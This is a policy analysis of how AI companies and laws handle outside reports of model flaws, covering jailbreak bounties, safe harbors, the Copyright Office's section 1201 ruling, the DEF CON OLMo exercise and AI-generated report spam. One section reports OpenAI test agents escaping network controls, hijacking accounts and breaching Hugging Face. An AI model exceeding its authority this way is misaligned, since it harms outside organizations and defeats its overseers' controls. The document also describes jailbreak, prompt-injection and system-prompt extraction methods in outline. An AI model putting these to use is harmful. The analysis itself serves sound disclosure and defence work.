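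A company should accept a report of a jailbreak that extracts weapons information, whether or not it calls the jailbreak a vulnerability. The arguments that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that the information is available elsewhere both fail in this case. Whether the company should offer money to the general public is less clear. An open bounty would encourage many people to try to extract weapons information, and some might keep what they found. That is a good reason to vet paid testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Everyone else should still have a way to report, because an unvetted researcher who already has such a jailbreak needs a safe place to send it.

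A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long he has to return a coat. The chatbot says 90 days, but the shop's limit is 30. He returns the coat after two months, and the shop refuses to refund him. On the outcome view, there is no vulnerability because nobody attacked the chatbot or altered the shop's records.

Whether there is a flaw depends partly on how often this happens. Cattell and colleagues distinguish one-off errors within the expected error rate from systematic ones. If the chatbot gives the wrong limit once in 10,000 conversations, the shop may correct only that customer's case. If it does so whenever someone mentions a coat, the reporter has found a fault that the shop can reproduce.

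The report should probably go to the shop, because the shop can make the chatbot quote the policy word for word. The company that built the underlying model may not know the policy or control the chatbot's instructions. The shop should accept the report but has little need to offer a bounty, since customers who lose money already have a reason to complain. If a stranger could plant text that changed the chatbot's answer for other customers, this would be an indirect prompt injection.

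Some bias appears only across many users. For example, a company might use an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview, and the tool might select 30 percent of the men and 24 percent of equally qualified women. No applicant can detect this from her own result, so a rejected woman could report only her rejection in a feedback form.

A report needs a large and fair sample. With 50 men and 50 women, the tool would select 15 men and 12 women, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With 1,000 of each, it would select 300 men and 240 women, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 times. Even a large sample can mislead if the reporter left out cases that did not fit. Cattell and colleagues therefore let the vendor reject a report on statistical grounds, but the panel can ask for the vendor's own data before accepting that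 reason.

Google is right here that content problems require many observations, but that is a reason to accept research reports. People who complain through an in-product button mostly cannot know that they were treated differently. An outsider who collects a fair sample can supply that evidence. ProPublica journalists did similar work in 2016, when they investigated racial bias in COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

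Microsoft at least lets researchers report such findings under its fairness category. Payment seems justified because this research is slow and expensive, and the finder may gain nothing personally. A contest like Twitter's may suit this work better than a standing bounty, since the organizer can supply data and set the statistical standard beforehand.

**An agent that exceeds its authority.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, though no outside attacker had told them to. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that OpenAI was internally testing its models' cybersecurity abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached other organizations' systems.

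The agents plainly violated security properties, so under the outcome view, the systems they broke through had vulnerabilities. But if the companies repaired all of those weaknesses, the agents might still look for others. The agents' conduct was also a flaw in OpenAI's system, because OpenAI intended them to stay within the test. Rehberger's distinction between accidents and adversaries does not settle the classification, because this was an accident for OpenAI, but Hugging Face had to defend itself against something that acted like an adversary.

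OpenAI's safety bounty covers only active products, and requiring finders to reproduce the behavior would be dangerous in the Hugging Face case, because reproducing it could mean attacking another company. Outsiders still supplied useful evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. Other researchers agreed that the activity looked like an attempt to map the network, but they found no evidence that it caused a breach.

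OpenAI said that it had already disclosed the May event and privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. But it acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. Developers should therefore accept evidence from people who see an agent's effects on outside systems, even if those people cannot identify the model or explain why it acted. OpenAI's response also weakens the argument that misbehavior has no definite remedy. The company promised stricter network limits, better isolated test environments, stronger access controls and more monitoring, none of which requires first changing what the model tends to do.

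### The UK's position on safeguard bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post of September 2, 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), supports disclosure programs for jailbreaks, with conditions. It calls the subject "safeguard bypass", a term that leaves open whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in the traditional sense.

*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a passage from the post that lists jailbreaking, agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection as ways to bypass safeguards. Google and OpenAI pay for some agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection attacks but exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. The UK agencies classify all three by the protection that failed, whereas the companies look mainly at who was harmed and how.

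Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies thought the new OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could help reduce the risk. They hoped such programs would keep safeguards effective after release, encourage responsible disclosure and let researchers practice their skills. They recommended a clear scope, an internal review to deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They also warned that a program does not by itself make a model safer and that triage could take a lot of work.

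The agencies drew partly on AISI's experience helping judge a public contest in attacking AI agents. According to Professional Security, they discussed both bounty programs and disclosure programs for safeguard bypasses, so a company could accept reports without paying for them. They also wanted developers to have sound basic security practices first, because otherwise staff might mishandle the reports.

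Barton-Cooper's experience in October 2025 illustrates the concern. He reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address the company gives for model issues. He included screenshots of extremely harmful responses, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out whether staff had read his.

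The UK agencies left several questions open, including how to fix the weaknesses people report, what incentives to offer and how public the programs should be. Parsons discussed openness and incentives in March 2026. He expects safeguard testing to become more important to crowdsourced security programs, though he was writing for Intigriti, which sells bug bounty services and would benefit from that change.

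The agencies also asked how anyone should judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a model will be used. The same jailbreak might be trivial in a chatbot that only writes stories and serious in an agent with access to a company's email. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale partly addresses this by rating what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. Anthropic also proposes raising the rating when a bypass cannot be fixed soon, whereas OpenAI had treated the lack of a direct fix as a reason to exclude model safety issues from its bounty. The scale so far covers only cyberattacks, so companies would still need other ways to judge the severity of jailbreaks involving biology, biased treatment or dangerous medical advice.

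## Legal protection for outside researchers and duties on developers

A researcher has to produce a jailbreak before reporting it, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. Testers in the private biology bounties have the company's permission, but someone who tests a public chatbot without an invitation may lose their account. In the United States, they may also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Losing the account is more likely than facing a legal claim, but the legal protections proposed so far do less to prevent it.

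### Account suspensions

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what safety testers do, including jailbreaking. A single forbidden request can therefore trigger a suspension. The terms let companies close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

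Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney suspended the most. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check these cases. They also drew on their own experience and that of colleagues who had done such research, which leaves out anyone deterred from starting.

The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him twice after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

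The threat of suspension also affects which systems people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's Llama models were popular with researchers partly because anyone could download and test them without risking an account. OpenAI's models were popular because they were capable, widely used and accessible from other software. Many researchers still hesitated to attack them, although OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Some may have chosen milder attacks over more dangerous ones. A researcher's main protection is a promise from the company or a way to appeal. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

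### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. It allows civil lawsuits and criminal charges. Breaking into another user's account would clearly fall under it.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A jailbreaker who types into the ordinary chat window arguably enters nothing that is off limits. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers set those limits or whether contracts can too. If contracts can, a company could argue that a prompt its terms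 forbid goes beyond the user's authorization.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the law on adversarial attacks against models is complicated. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged in its response that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues cited this as evidence that companies might use such arguments. But OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's claims, so the example shows little about when a company would sue a researcher.

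In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue. It also protects only researchers who are testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages patients to stop their medication is not looking for either in the usual sense.

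### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments, a legal safe harbor and a technical safe harbor. Both would cover research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including harmful output unrelated to computer security.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue a researcher who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across another person's data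 would have to stop, report it, and delete all copies.

The most important condition is who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this. A promise of protection on those terms gives researchers little security, because the company can withdraw it after seeing an embarrassing result. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard that researchers could defend in court.

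Under the technical safe harbor, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research and would restore any suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's API keys (credentials for using a model from other software). The institution would then be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review.

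One objection is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered this well for the legal safe harbor: a court or company would examine the person's conduct afterwards, and anyone who had broken the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the requests are still arriving, and a researcher's request for weapons instructions can look exactly like an attacker's. Vetting researchers in advance helps, but it brings back some of the selectivity that the proposal was meant to reduce. An appeal avoids that but may take too long to be useful to the research.

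A company's promise also can't prevent a prosecution. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research but had not yet done so for AI safety research.

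### The Copyright Office's decision of October 2024

Section 1201 generally forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers security research, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator, so it offers little to someone who tests a company's hosted chatbot without permission.

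In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and a group of academics supported an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, which would cover biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Opponents included the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the wording was broad enough to cover disc players and that it was too early to make rules for such a new technology.

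The Librarian denied the exemption in a final rule that the Federal Register (2024) published on October 28, 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the full reasoning. The Register narrowed the question to company-hosted generative AI that researchers test without permission. She doubted that section 1201 forbade what the researchers wanted to do, and examined three kinds of barrier separately.

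The first was the login. A system that checks passwords is a standard example of an access control, so hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described acts such as opening a new account after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user had no right to them. Southen may have broken Midjourney's terms by opening extra accounts, but on this reading doing so did not violate section 1201.

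The second barrier was the rate limit, which restricts how often a user can send requests. The Register found that rate limits do not control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the statute requires. One supposed way around them was to wait longer between requests, which OpenAI's documentation recommends.

The Register's findings on the third barrier, the model's safeguards, bear most directly on jailbreaks. These safeguards include filters on prompts and answers, hidden instructions added to the user's text, and training that makes harmful output less likely. The Register reasoned that a lock under section 1201 must require some information or process to open it, as a password system does, and that the safeguards do not, since a nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets through. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even when nobody was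 trying to evade them.

She added that a jailbreak prompt probably isn't circumvention even if the safeguards count as a lock. The system processes it like any other prompt, and the user faces consequences only because the company decides the prompt broke its terms. She thought an attack that appends seemingly random text to a forbidden request came closest to circumvention, but doubted even this disabled the safeguard.

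The Register also found no good evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. In one study, researchers limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, and they did not report any fear of a copyright claim. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions, and concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms. An exemption would not have changed that, and it might have implied that all research outside its terms was illegal.

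The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract system prompts. Developers often train models not to reveal these prompts, and NTIA thought that extracting one with a jailbreak would be circumvention. A bounty hunter might realistically attempt this, since Google's 2023 criteria accepted some reports of extracted system prompts. NTIA also gave weight to academics' statements that section 1201 had a chilling effect on their work, but the Register considered those statements too vague.

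Supporters of the exemption took some comfort from the denial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the rationale "good news" because the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. That seems right, and the clarification may be worth more to researchers than a narrow exemption would have been. But the Register limited her findings to the evidence before her and said she was not approving the conduct. A court deciding an actual claim could still side with NTIA on system prompts.

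The Register and the Librarian thought that AI research deserved attention from Congress. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that denying the proposed exemption for AI security research was not a judgment on the underlying policy (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported that GitHub, the code-hosting company, was asking developers which section 1201 issues to prioritize. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists a December 7, 2026 deadline for supporters of new or expanded exemptions to submit their first round of evidence. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that the Register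 intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which needs further review, so the security research exemption should continue.

### Company safe harbors since 2024

In early 2024, company safe harbors mostly covered traditional security research, such as work on unauthorized account access. OpenAI was a partial exception because it had extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who still found its limits ambiguous. The table compares the four companies at that time. Longpre and colleagues did not assess Microsoft, whose row describes the safe harbor in its bounty terms.

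| Company | Safe harbor | Coverage of safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Some research on models, including academic safety research |
| Google | Unclear | None identified |
| Microsoft | Yes, for research within its bounty terms | Worded for security vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic | Yes, but Anthropic alone judged good faith | Security issues only |

Google's entry is unclear. Longpre and colleagues named it in their text among companies with bug bounties "and even safe harbors", but recorded no safe harbor for it in their comparison.

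Wording that covers only security remained common in the wider industry. The safe harbor policy that IBM (2025) issued in February 2025 protects good-faith testing or investigation of a "security flaw or vulnerability", much like the Justice Department's definition. This would cover a researcher who makes a model leak another customer's records, but probably not one who shows that a model rejects qualified women more often than men.

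HackerOne (2026) tried to close this gap with a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on January 20, 2026. Companies can use it alongside the safe harbor HackerOne has offered for ordinary security research since 2022. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized research. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne wants to protect people who study AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security faults.

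These promises closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement does not mention account suspensions or appeals, which the technical half mainly addressed. An exemption from the terms of service might remove the usual reason for a suspension, but it would not by itself stop an automatic system from closing a researcher's account.

The protection also applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a researcher tests whether a malicious invitation in another company's calendar service can take over an AI agent, the agent's developer can authorize the attack on its agent but not on the calendar service. HackerOne had described a related problem to the Copyright Office in 2024, in which a model's developer runs a bounty but other businesses that deploy the model have not agreed to any testing.

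HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt its new safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no adopters, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has adopted the text. Anyone can submit a report through Anthropic's HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but that open invitation does not amount to a promise not to sue or suspend people who report.

### What binding rules require

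The main European and American rules adopted since the pledge do not create a general duty to accept outsiders' reports of model misbehavior, act on them and protect the people who send them, though some include parts of such a duty.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to protecting outside researchers. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to give independent evaluators access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing within certain rules. This would cover account bans as well as lawsuits. However, the promise is to evaluators who receive access under the code, and it does not clearly extend to someone who tests a chatbot uninvited. The code mentions bug bounties only as one example of how a company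 might monitor a released model.

**The EU Cyber Resilience Act** is binding. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to notify authorities of severe security incidents and of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty does not protect researchers or require manufacturers to accept their reports. Under the act's original timetable, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address, and fix vulnerabilities without delay, from December 2027. Those duties resemble an ordinary vulnerability disclosure program, but they concern security faults in products, so they would not cover a jailbreak that only produces harmful text. Many purely online services also fall outside the act.

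**US state laws.** California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects certain employees who raise concerns. Members of the public can also report such incidents to a state office, but the law does not require developers to accept outside reports or protect outside testers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents to the state and does not give outside researchers a safe harbor.

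The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it places no binding duty on them to accept, protect or act on outside reports.

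## How reports are reproduced, judged and filtered

A company's staff have to check whether a report is true. Google's engineers could check Brutecat's phone-number attack by repeating it, because the old form gave the same answer to the same query. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and developers keep updating them. There may also be no document specifying what the model should have answered, so two engineers can see the same output and disagree about whether it is a fault.

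Reports also tend to lack the details an engineer needs to repeat the test. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 reporting systems, most of which ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. "Claude" could mean any of several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. People also use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. An engineer who tries the wrong combination may conclude that a real flaw doesn't exist. A longer form would help the engineer but put off some reporters. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

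### How many runs are enough

OpenAI accepts a report of an attack that hijacks an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. Suppose an engineer runs the attack ten times and it works five times, just enough to qualify. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from a few trials, runs from about 24 to 76 percent, so the attack's true success rate could be well below or well above half.

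The engineer will therefore often make the wrong decision. An attack with a true success rate of 30 percent passes this check about 15 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 percent, well above the threshold, fails it about 17 percent of the time.

A researcher can also improve the odds by choosing which runs to submit. Someone with the 30 percent attack could run five batches of ten and send only the best one, which has about a 56 percent chance of containing at least five successes. The company can prevent this by running the attack itself or asking for a record of every attempt.

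More runs narrow the range considerably. Fifty successes in 100 runs put an attack's true success rate between about 40 and 60 percent. An attack that works 30 percent of the time would reach 50 successes in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 runs. Sending a chatbot the same prompt 100 times is easy, but testing an agent takes longer if someone has to restore its shopping basket, inbox or files before each run.

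Even a precisely measured success rate can understate the danger to a victim if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose a malicious email has a 5 percent chance of making an executive's AI assistant leak her files, and the attacker sends 50 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The 5 percent rate for a single email is far below OpenAI's threshold. The researcher could argue that the attack is the whole batch, which works well over half the time, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept that argument.

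The attempts may not be independent. A filter might block the sender after the first email, or the executive's settings might make her assistant immune to all 50. So an engineer needs to know how often one attempt works, how many attempts an attacker could make unnoticed, and whether they would all fail for the same reason.

### The 2024 test of judging reports against a model's documentation

Repeated runs don't help if nobody has established what the model is supposed to do. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, the Allen Institute for AI let attendees test its open language model, OLMo, against a written specification. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which tried out the coordinated flaw disclosure proposed by Cattell and colleagues. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organizers paid $7,400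 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The organizers deliberately exaggerated in OLMo's model card, writing that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, would prevent harmful uses. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, then judged whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card.

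The panel checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. It sent most reports back after the quick check. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it happened systematically. One successful jailbreak may point to a general weakness, but it may also be a rare failure that the participant found by trying many prompts.

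Participants found this frustrating, so during the first day the panel began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for single ones. The change annoyed a security engineer who had relied on the $50 awards, but he went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have persisted without the early awards. They recommend that companies recognize single-prompt findings but limit how many they pay for.

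The organizers' setup caused other problems. While processing reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than intended. When it flagged a prompt, the software asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, when it should have inserted a refusal automatically. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected how the two models were connected more than how either model behaved on its own. Participants could not see how the organizers had connected the models, and a company's outside testers often can't see how its system is put together either.

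The panel also had to decide which answers were harmful. Sometimes this depended on why the user wanted the information, or on whether a subject was taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel consulted legal experts and had to look up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company that can't judge reports about a particular use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

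The organizers were better at preventing selective reporting. Their software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the runs in which an attack failed. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

One successful report shows a limitation of judging models by their documentation. A policy researcher demonstrated that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although the model card could be read as supporting this use. In response, the panel added a statement to the card that OLMo was not suitable for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make responsible users much less likely to submit invented court decisions, as some lawyers have done. But the model could still give the same advice, and people who use a chatbot built on a model probably won't read the model card first.

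The exercise took place more than two years ago and relied on staff who could help participants in person. Several of its organizers have since worked on *FLARE-AI*, a reporting form that asks a few classification questions, then shows only the relevant fields. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic still judge reports against their own bounty rules, and none has publicly adopted a panel like the one at DEF CON.

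McGregor and colleagues also recommended filtering reports by the sender's track record. Bounty platforms have since used such filters much more, mainly to deal with AI-written reports.

### The flood of machine-written reports

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty opened in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that fewer than 5 percent did in 2025. The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports to find each real vulnerability, up from six or seven. Many of the invalid reports were "AI slop", plausible text about faults that did not exist.

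Stenberg had considered dropping the rewards months earlier. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he recognized that this would deter some highly skilled researchers and might not stop the bad reports, because many of the people sending them sincerely believed they were helping. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, and moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell substantially, but GitHub's reporting tools proved unsuitable, so the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without offering money.

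The reports then improved, which Stenberg had not expected. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), he wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with some AI help, and 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities. Together these figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025. By late May, in a post that Willison (2026) highlighted, Stenberg said that more than one report was arriving each day and that he was spending almost all his working time on them.

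Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, rather than the end of the bounty, for the improvement in curl's reports, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of other projects noticed the same improvement. The case shows that a project can receive many good reports without paying for them, at least if it is as well known as curl. It also shows that filtering out bad reports can still leave staff with too much work, because they have to fix the faults that the good reports identify.

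Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, had a similar surge. In March 2026 it said its queues had grown by more than 334 percent in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that most of the submissions were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Bugcrowd later said the basic cause was that AI had made convincing reports easy to write without making them easy to check.

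Some senders were inexperienced people who had not checked their AI tools' output. Others appeared to be security firms that sent vague reports from several accounts to use Bugcrowd's decisions as free training data for their own AI systems.

### New rules for reporters

Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that submit reports in bulk, and may suspend an account for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports that came from AI or automation without proper checking. It also limits how many reports an account with a poor record can have waiting for review at once. In May 2026 Bugcrowd began requiring proof of identity from anyone reporting to the bounties it manages, but not from people reporting to its unpaid vulnerability disclosure programs.

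GitHub announced stricter standards in the same month. Reports must now include a working demonstration of the attack, not just a description of what an attacker might do. GitHub welcomes AI use if the researcher has checked the result. In July, GitHub (2026) lowered the rewards in its public program and created an invitation-only program that pays more. Newcomers to the public program can make up to four submissions while they build a record on HackerOne.

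Requiring a working demonstration can exclude reports of real faults. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys. Triage staff closed the reports without a reward because GitGuardian had not proved that the keys could be exploited. Proving it would have required carrying out an actual attack.

Some programs now make researchers risk money. The bounty platform Cantina takes a deposit with each submission. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, and refunds it if it rejects a report made in good faith. Firedancer, which makes software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, is stricter. In *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, Ng (2026) writes that since October 2026 Firedancer has required researchers to destroy one SOL, the network's token, for each report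 they want considered for a reward. They lose the token even if the report is a duplicate. A researcher who earns a reward for one report in five would spend five tokens per reward on average.

Stenberg had rejected a fee for curl. He thought that international payments and disputes would create more work and that the fee would deter some people with real findings.

Platforms also use AI to sort reports. Ng reports that HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and that HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, said it triages 70 percent of submissions without human involvement. These accounts don't show how many valid reports the systems reject by mistake. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, paused all new submissions, according to SecurityWeek.

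### When rules against spam cost more than they save

Any rule that makes reporting harder may also drive away good researchers. Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off, extending an earlier one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. In the model, expert researchers and criminal attackers race to find the same severe bugs in a company's product. The company pays a bounty if a researcher finds a bug first and suffers a breach if an attacker does.

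Oyama and colleagues use "friction" to mean the burden that the platform's rules place on each researcher, such as the time needed to build a demonstration or the risk of losing a deposit. Attackers avoid it because they don't submit reports. Each researcher who joins the program reduces the others' chances of a reward, so researchers keep joining until the expected reward only just makes up for the friction. When the platform raises the friction, some leave.

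The company's expected cost, leaving out minor bugs, is:

cost = K × (m × A × D + n × R × p) + β × n × e

K is the probability that a severe bug remains when the company releases the product. Each of the m attackers has a chance A of finding the bug first and causing damage D. Each of the n researchers has a chance R of finding it first and earning the bounty p. The last term is the cost of triage, where β is the cost per unit of the researchers' total search effort, which is n times each one's effort e. Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports is proportional to this total effort.

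In their main example, stricter rules reduce the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who stay have fewer rivals and search harder, but total effort still falls from about 9.3 to 3.7. The effect on the company depends on β:

| Triage cost per unit of effort (β) | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
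| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The units are arbitrary. If triage costs nothing, the company loses 1.18 under the stricter rules, because the additional breaches cost more than it saves on bounties. The rules also reduce triage effort by about 5.6, which saves the company about 5.6 times β. They therefore save money overall only if β is above 1.18 divided by 5.6, or about 0.21.

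This threshold rises with the damage a breach would cause, so strict rules are riskiest for the companies that a breach would hurt most. The platform may not notice the harm, because each remaining researcher succeeds more often and the program appears to be working well.

These results assume the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, if the company instead adjusts the bounty to the best level, it never benefits from stricter rules, because it could reduce the number of researchers just as well by paying less.

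The model contains no spam, which seriously limits its use for judging rules against spam. All the reports come from experts' searches, and each costs the same to process. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore leaves out the rules' main benefit, fewer worthless reports. They also chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real programs. If researchers and attackers mostly look for different bugs, losing researchers does less harm than the model predicts. The model is good evidence that these rules can do hidden harm, but it can't establish whether Bugcrowd's or GitHub's rules do more harm than good.

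Oyama and colleagues offer a test that a company could apply. A rule has helped if it saves more on triage and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a company saves $300,000 and receives two fewer such reports. If a breach costs $100,000, the rule has helped even if attackers find both unreported bugs. If a breach costs $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might find neither.

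### Evidence about AI products

Little public evidence exists on how machine-written reports affect bounties for AI products. Bugcrowd's figures cover its whole platform, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of the reports it received were machine-written or invalid. The flood of reports described by Help Net Security, which led Google to freeze product reports in October 2026, hit Google's open-source bounty, not its AI program. The detailed figures from curl and the cryptocurrency platforms also concern ordinary software.

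AI products might be more exposed to fake reports in one respect, because anyone can invent a transcript of a chatbot misbehaving, and staff may have to run the prompt many times before they can dismiss it. But a company that hosts its own model may be able to check what the researcher's account sent and received, as the panel at DEF CON could. The private biology bounties probably receive little spam, since OpenAI and Anthropic choose who can take part.

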